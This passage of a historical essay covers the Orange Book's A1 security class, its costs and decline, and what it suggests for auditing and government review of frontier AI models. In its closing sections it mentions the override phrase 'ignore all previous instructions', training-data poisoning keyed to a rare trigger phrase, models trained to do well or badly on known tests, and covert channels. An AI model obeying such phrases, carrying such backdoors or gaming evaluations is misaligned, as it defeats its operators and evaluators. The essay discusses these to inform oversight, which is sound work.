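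These explanations overlap, since export controls made the market smaller. But the kernel also had problems that lifting the controls would not have solved. Its hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's latest machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting local computers, and potential users complained. It was also a time-sharing system, and customers were moving to workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect to recover the cost. The export controls look like a contributing cause, but nobody can say how much they mattered without Digital's sales forecasts.

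Honeywell's experience also points to a weak market. It sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market for a B3 system. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Secure systems took years to build and evaluate, so they were expensive and out of date when they arrived. Buyers chose cheaper, newer products, which kept the market for secure systems small and their price high. This account is compatible with Schell's view as well as Lipner's, because a government that insisted on A1 might have broken the circle. Lipner doubts that the government was a big enough customer to change how manufacturers built their products.

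### What high assurance cost

In 2012 Congress was considering bills to protect operators of critical infrastructure who followed the best commercial practice. Schell told Yost, without giving figures, that requiring verifiable protection instead would be "simply not significantly more expensive" and might even be cheaper.

Smith did have figures from LOCK, a project begun by Honeywell that he joined in the early 1990s. Its developers spent 211,000 hours on the trusted computing base, the part on which security depended. That is roughly a hundred years of work for one person. The total includes ordinary design, coding and testing as well as the extra work for assurance, but Smith says that formal assurance accounted for a lot of it.

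When the two men discussed these numbers in 2013, Schell said they were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, especially BLACKER, and concluded that LOCK had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith replied that Schell had no documents to support this and that peer-reviewed papers about LOCK contradicted his claim. From what is known, BLACKER does not seem to have been easy. Development began in 1984, and the system received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. On average, its developers wrote and proved their specifications about three times before they got the level of detail right.

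Schell could still be right on the narrower point that a company building on an existing kernel does not have to pay to develop it again, which was the business Gemini was in. But someone has to pay the first time, and LOCK is the only A1-style project discussed here with a measured cost.

LOCK also shows how little support such a project could expect. It became the base for the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified and less classified networks. The NSA had commissioned the guard and was willing to use it, but would not pay for the final A1 evaluation, so the guard never got the rating. This fits Schell's complaint about the agency.

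Smith was also sceptical about how much formal methods could find. In a 90-day study of the guard, the testing team found far more flaws than the assurance team. But the study counted flaws of every kind, and many would have had nothing to do with leaking secrets.

### Evaluated products under attack

Lipner's most damaging claim is that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He says this became evident after independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s.

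He does not break this down by class. Four-fifths of Orange Book evaluations were at B1 or below, where the evaluators asked for little assurance, and Schell had never expected such products to resist a determined adversary. Schaefer likewise complained that Microsoft's C2 systems needed regular security patches. If Lipner is right, this is strong evidence that a C2 rating was a poor guide to security, but it is very little evidence about A1. The C2 result matters because the government had promoted that class.

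Schell had no good evidence that A1 systems did better. On a panel in 2013, he said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and gave BLACKER and the evaluated version of Multics as examples. Smith had used Multics systems that people fixed and improved over time. Schell and some NSA veterans answered that one Multics at the agency had run for 20 years without a patch. Smith noted that this does not show it stayed secure. Very few A1 systems existed, and outside researchers had little chance to attack them.

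### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American companies' products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and many adopted a shared European standard. A company that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe had to have its product evaluated twice. In the 1990s governments negotiated a single replacement, the Common Criteria, which they signed in 1999.

The Common Criteria separated security features from assurance. Under the Orange Book, a product with simple functions could not get a high rating, however carefully its makers had checked it. European critics thought this was a mistake, because simple products are the easiest to verify. Under the Common Criteria, a document called a protection profile can set out the features a type of product needs, and assurance is rated on a separate scale from EAL1 to EAL7.

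Schell had opposed this kind of flexibility in 1982, arguing that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. Schaefer agreed and thought the many possible combinations would confuse even expert buyers.

By 2013 Smith counted 200 to 300 Common Criteria evaluations a year, compared with 76 in the whole life of the Orange Book. Most were at EAL4, which some people considered barely tolerable, and few were higher. According to a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, an EAL4 evaluation cost between $150,000 and $350,000 and took between nine and 25 months.

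By 2005 some national schemes doubted that detailed examination of products and their design documents was worth it. They eventually concluded that it brought no benefit, and turned to narrow specifications with tests for each feature. In March 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner found one high-assurance product from the Orange Book years still on sale at the time, an updated version of SCOMP.

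## How the history is used in debates on AI standards

In 2014, Muehlhauser asked Schell whether anyone had ever worried about a computer security problem that was still ten or twenty years away, and started early because each piece of research would have to build on the one before. The question was relevant to Muehlhauser's AI safety organisation, which wanted people to prepare for AI systems that nobody had yet built. But neither man mentioned AI, and Schell does not seem to have discussed it publicly since.

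Muehlhauser suggested the confinement problem as one example: how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Butler Lampson had described it in 1973, long before anyone was known to have caught such an attack. Schell agreed, but said the work had begun earlier, with the Ware Report and the Anderson panel. The panel expected its programme to need a decade or two of sequential research. The dates support Schell's account, since the panel met in 1972 and SCOMP had its A1 rating by January 1985.

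Schell did not find the example encouraging. In the few cases he knew of, people had rarely managed to use the results when the problem arrived. Honeywell had invested in Multics for years, and Intel had used scarce transistors for protection rings, but neither company earned much from it. He also listed six problems he had called unsolved in 2001, including hidden functions in hardware and covert timing channels. Many were already in the Orange Book's notes on a class beyond A1. He thought the list still held in 2014, and mainly blamed "the persistent decision not to apply significant resources". For people worried about AI, the interview supports starting early but gives little reason to expect that anyone will use what they find.

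### Warnings from earlier standards

Lipner calls the Orange Book a "cautionary tale" for people who want to mandate better cybersecurity. Two works from 2025 apply similar caution to AI.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker starts from the problem Schell inherited, which was that users of time-sharing computers might look at each other's data. Many experts were sure the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success" and expects its failures to be instructive for AI.

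Microsoft published Baker's study as one of eight on testing in different fields. Its summary of the eight, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, credits Baker with the idea that early design choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. Experts from all eight fields agreed that such choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book is a good example. It was written with military time-sharing machines in mind and put secrecy first, and its classes still reflected this after customers' needs had changed.

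Choi gives more detailed evidence from a different agency in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the civilian body Walker had considered as a home for the Center. A 1965 law required it to write standards for federal computing. The Bureau was short of money and staff, and each standard took about three years, or five if the Bureau worked with an industry group.

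The bureau's rules on programming languages show what went wrong. In 1980 it limited federal programmers to COBOL, BASIC and FORTRAN. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple chose more capable languages, but the bureau did not approve C, one of the most popular, until 1991. It tried to control exceptions strictly, but eventually let agency heads ignore a standard without a written request. Choi argues that these rigid rules pushed agencies towards commercial software, which was cheaper and did more. The bureau's guidance on testing was little more successful. It relied on developers planning everything in advance, and projects that tried this often ran late and over budget.

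Encryption was the exception. An encryption algorithm does one job, and people can measure how strong and fast it is. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST chose in an open competition and published in 2001, was a great success. Choi concludes that federal software standards work best when the task is narrow, and sees no expert consensus on software in general for an agency to find. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is accordingly voluntary and lets organisations choose their own measures and thresholds, so a company can say it has adopted the framework without changing anything.

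The success of encryption supports Schell's case. A security kernel is much bigger than an encryption algorithm, but it also has one main job, which Bell and LaPadula's model defines exactly.

Schell and Choi also explain waivers differently. Schell thinks buyers waived strong requirements because they lacked resolve, while Choi describes waivers as a response to rules that did not work. Both things happened. Federal programmers had better languages available than the one the rules required, and lost something by complying. SACDIN's bidders said a kernel was impossible until they could not win the contract without one. Before applying either lesson to an AI rule, a government would need to know whether companies cannot meet the rule or don't want to, and companies have good reasons to obscure which it is.

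Schell (2017) repeated his lesson in a magazine article about the power grid. He wanted the government to sponsor prototypes of secure control systems and build a market for them among agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. He said this could deliver results in "only a couple years". Schell was president of Aesec, which supports GEMSOS, so he was asking for a market for his own product. Microsoft, on the cautious side, also has an interest, since it would have to comply with many AI rules. Choi writes that the company led the work on NIST's framework for secure software development to head off stricter alternatives.

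### Who checks, who pays and what compels companies

People planning how to oversee AI developers now face some of the same choices that the Center faced. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four ways to get companies to protect frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) from theft and tampering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors with access to confidential information examine companies' safety and security practices.

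A third plan is already American policy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to give the government early access to some models.

Neither the order nor the summaries of the other two works mention the Orange Book. Mitch and colleagues drew their lessons from seven compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The parallels with the Orange Book are therefore structural. The table compares the Orange Book with the four RAND options, the auditing proposal and the executive order.

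| Scheme | Who checks | What makes companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Mainly the Center's own evaluators | Federal buyers, who rarely insisted on the higher classes |
| Mandatory security standards | Government inspectors and testers | An act of Congress, with penalties |
| Approval for federal use | Outside assessors | Access to government business |
| Industry certification | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Reputation |
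| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody, formally | Market forces |
| Private auditing | Accredited private auditors | Purchasing rules and insurance, if governments and insurers adopt them |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing, formally |

Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. They worry that if approval for federal use is optional, strict requirements will put developers off. Few vendors went beyond C2, which suggests they are right to worry. Purchasing rules seem to bring companies up to the level that buyers enforce.

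No way of paying for evaluation has worked especially well. The government paid for the Center's own evaluations, and most of the products were in the lower classes. Under the Common Criteria, the company picks and pays the laboratory. *SoK* (Patel 2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, cites economists who think this creates a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

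Federal cloud computing has a similar problem. ProPublica reported that under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme, cloud companies hire and pay the outside firms that assess them. FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft product for sensitive government data despite years of concerns. The RAND option of approval for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

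### The NSA's new role

The executive order gives the NSA a central role, as it had in 1981. It directs agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the Federal Register text, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

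The Center evaluated how well a product could resist an attack, whereas the new benchmark measures how well a model can carry one out. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that this ability is unusually easy to test, because the model either exploits a real vulnerability or does not. That is convincing when the model succeeds, but when it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

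The main objection in the article is that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that chooses not to join. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Tews (*Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, 2026) that companies had released roughly six models in one recent 90-day period. He also wondered how voluntary the scheme would remain, since a president could publicly praise the companies that joined and criticise those that didn't.

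Secrecy is another difference. The Orange Book was public, and companies still spent years arguing over what it meant. With a classified benchmark, developers may never see the full test, although the order lets agencies share their assessments with them. Schell told Muehlhauser that the long-standing tendency towards classified security technology did not help research, and he cited the Orange Book as an example of the open approach.

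Choi's history of encryption contains a stronger warning. Before AES, the NSA compelled NIST to publish a standard for the Clipper chip, which used a secret algorithm and let the government decrypt messages. NIST received 318 comments against the proposal and two in favour, and the chip failed. The argument for secrecy is better for AI tests than for encryption algorithms, however, because a developer who knows the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them.

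The 60 days ended on 1 August. In July, Frazier had pointed out that agencies had missed deadlines in earlier AI orders. The Federation of American Scientists announced in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) a fellowship project for autumn 2026 on strengthening the order through independent assessment and through published criteria for trusted partners.

### How far the comparison with A1 holds

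A1 started from a policy that could be expressed mathematically. Nobody has a comparable definition of honesty or harmlessness for a general-purpose AI model. A1 also needed a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. A frontier AI model contains billions of numbers set by training, and there is no design specification to check them against.

Evaluators therefore depend heavily on testing, which has the same weakness as penetrate and patch. From 2022 to 2024, for example, users could often defeat the standing instructions of OpenAI's models by telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Blocking that phrase does not show that no other will work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. The trap door in Schell's story about McDonnell Douglas is the extreme case of this weakness.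 Similarly, someone who tampered with a model's training data might teach it to misbehave only on one rare phrase, which testers would be very unlikely to try.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. In 1982, by contrast, the Center could already name several systems as candidates for A1.

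The comparison works better if the AI model is one of the programs that a security kernel controls. The kernel's guarantee does not depend on what a program does, so it covers an AI model as well as a text editor with hidden code. However capable it was, a model running at Top Secret could not write to a Secret file unless the kernel or hardware had a flaw, though it might still find a covert channel.

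But AI could do much of the harm people fear without breaking these rules. A model allowed to write code can write dangerous code, and a model that advises an official can mislead them. People would also be tempted to exempt useful models from the kernel's rules, as they did with trusted subjects.

Frequent updates are a further problem. Patel, a former Common Criteria evaluator, explains that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration. A company can also narrow what evaluators examine, for instance by declaring that a separate system will handle logins. Patel lists continuous updates and AI components among the open problems for this kind of evaluation.

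Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change, with automated monitoring between larger reviews. SCOMP's evaluation took up to two and a half years, and an AI company might replace its model several times in that period. A1's rule that developers check each new version for unintended changes would be much harder to follow after retraining, which can alter a huge number of parameters at once.

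### Cheaper proofs

The cost of A1 may be a weaker objection than it used to be. AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI because a separate program checks each step. Digital never finished the VAX kernel's formal specification, and Smith said formal assurance took up a lot of LOCK's 211,000 hours. If AI can do most of this work quickly, secure products might reach the market before their hardware is obsolete. That would help break the circle of high prices and low demand that MacKenzie and Pottinger described.

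Proofs that take little work to produce could also go beyond A1, which required proofs only about the design. Schell listed formal methods for connecting the specification to the source code, and the source code to the compiled program, among the unsolved problems. If a proof covers the compiled program, a malicious compiler can no longer add a hidden function unnoticed. The proof would still depend on the hardware working as described, and it would not cover timing channels unless someone had modelled the timing.

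A proof also cannot show that the specification is the right one. BLACKER's developers needed about three attempts to get theirs right. AI could reduce the effort each attempt takes, and perhaps help to spot mistakes, but people would still have to decide what they wanted. McLean used System Z to show that a system can satisfy a theorem and protect nothing. The Military Message Experiment had the opposite problem, because its precise policy made email nearly unusable.

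Most of the difficulty with a frontier AI model is in specifying what it should do, so easier proofs would help more with the ordinary software around it. A1 is probably best suited to protecting a model's weights, the numbers set by training, from theft. The adversary could be a foreign intelligence service, which is what Schell designed A1 to withstand, and the weights may be valuable enough to justify the expense. It is also easy to state the basic policy that the weights must not leave the system. But the model has to send answers to its users, so some program needs permission to pass information out. People would have to check that program separately and make sure nobody could use the answers to smuggle out the weights.
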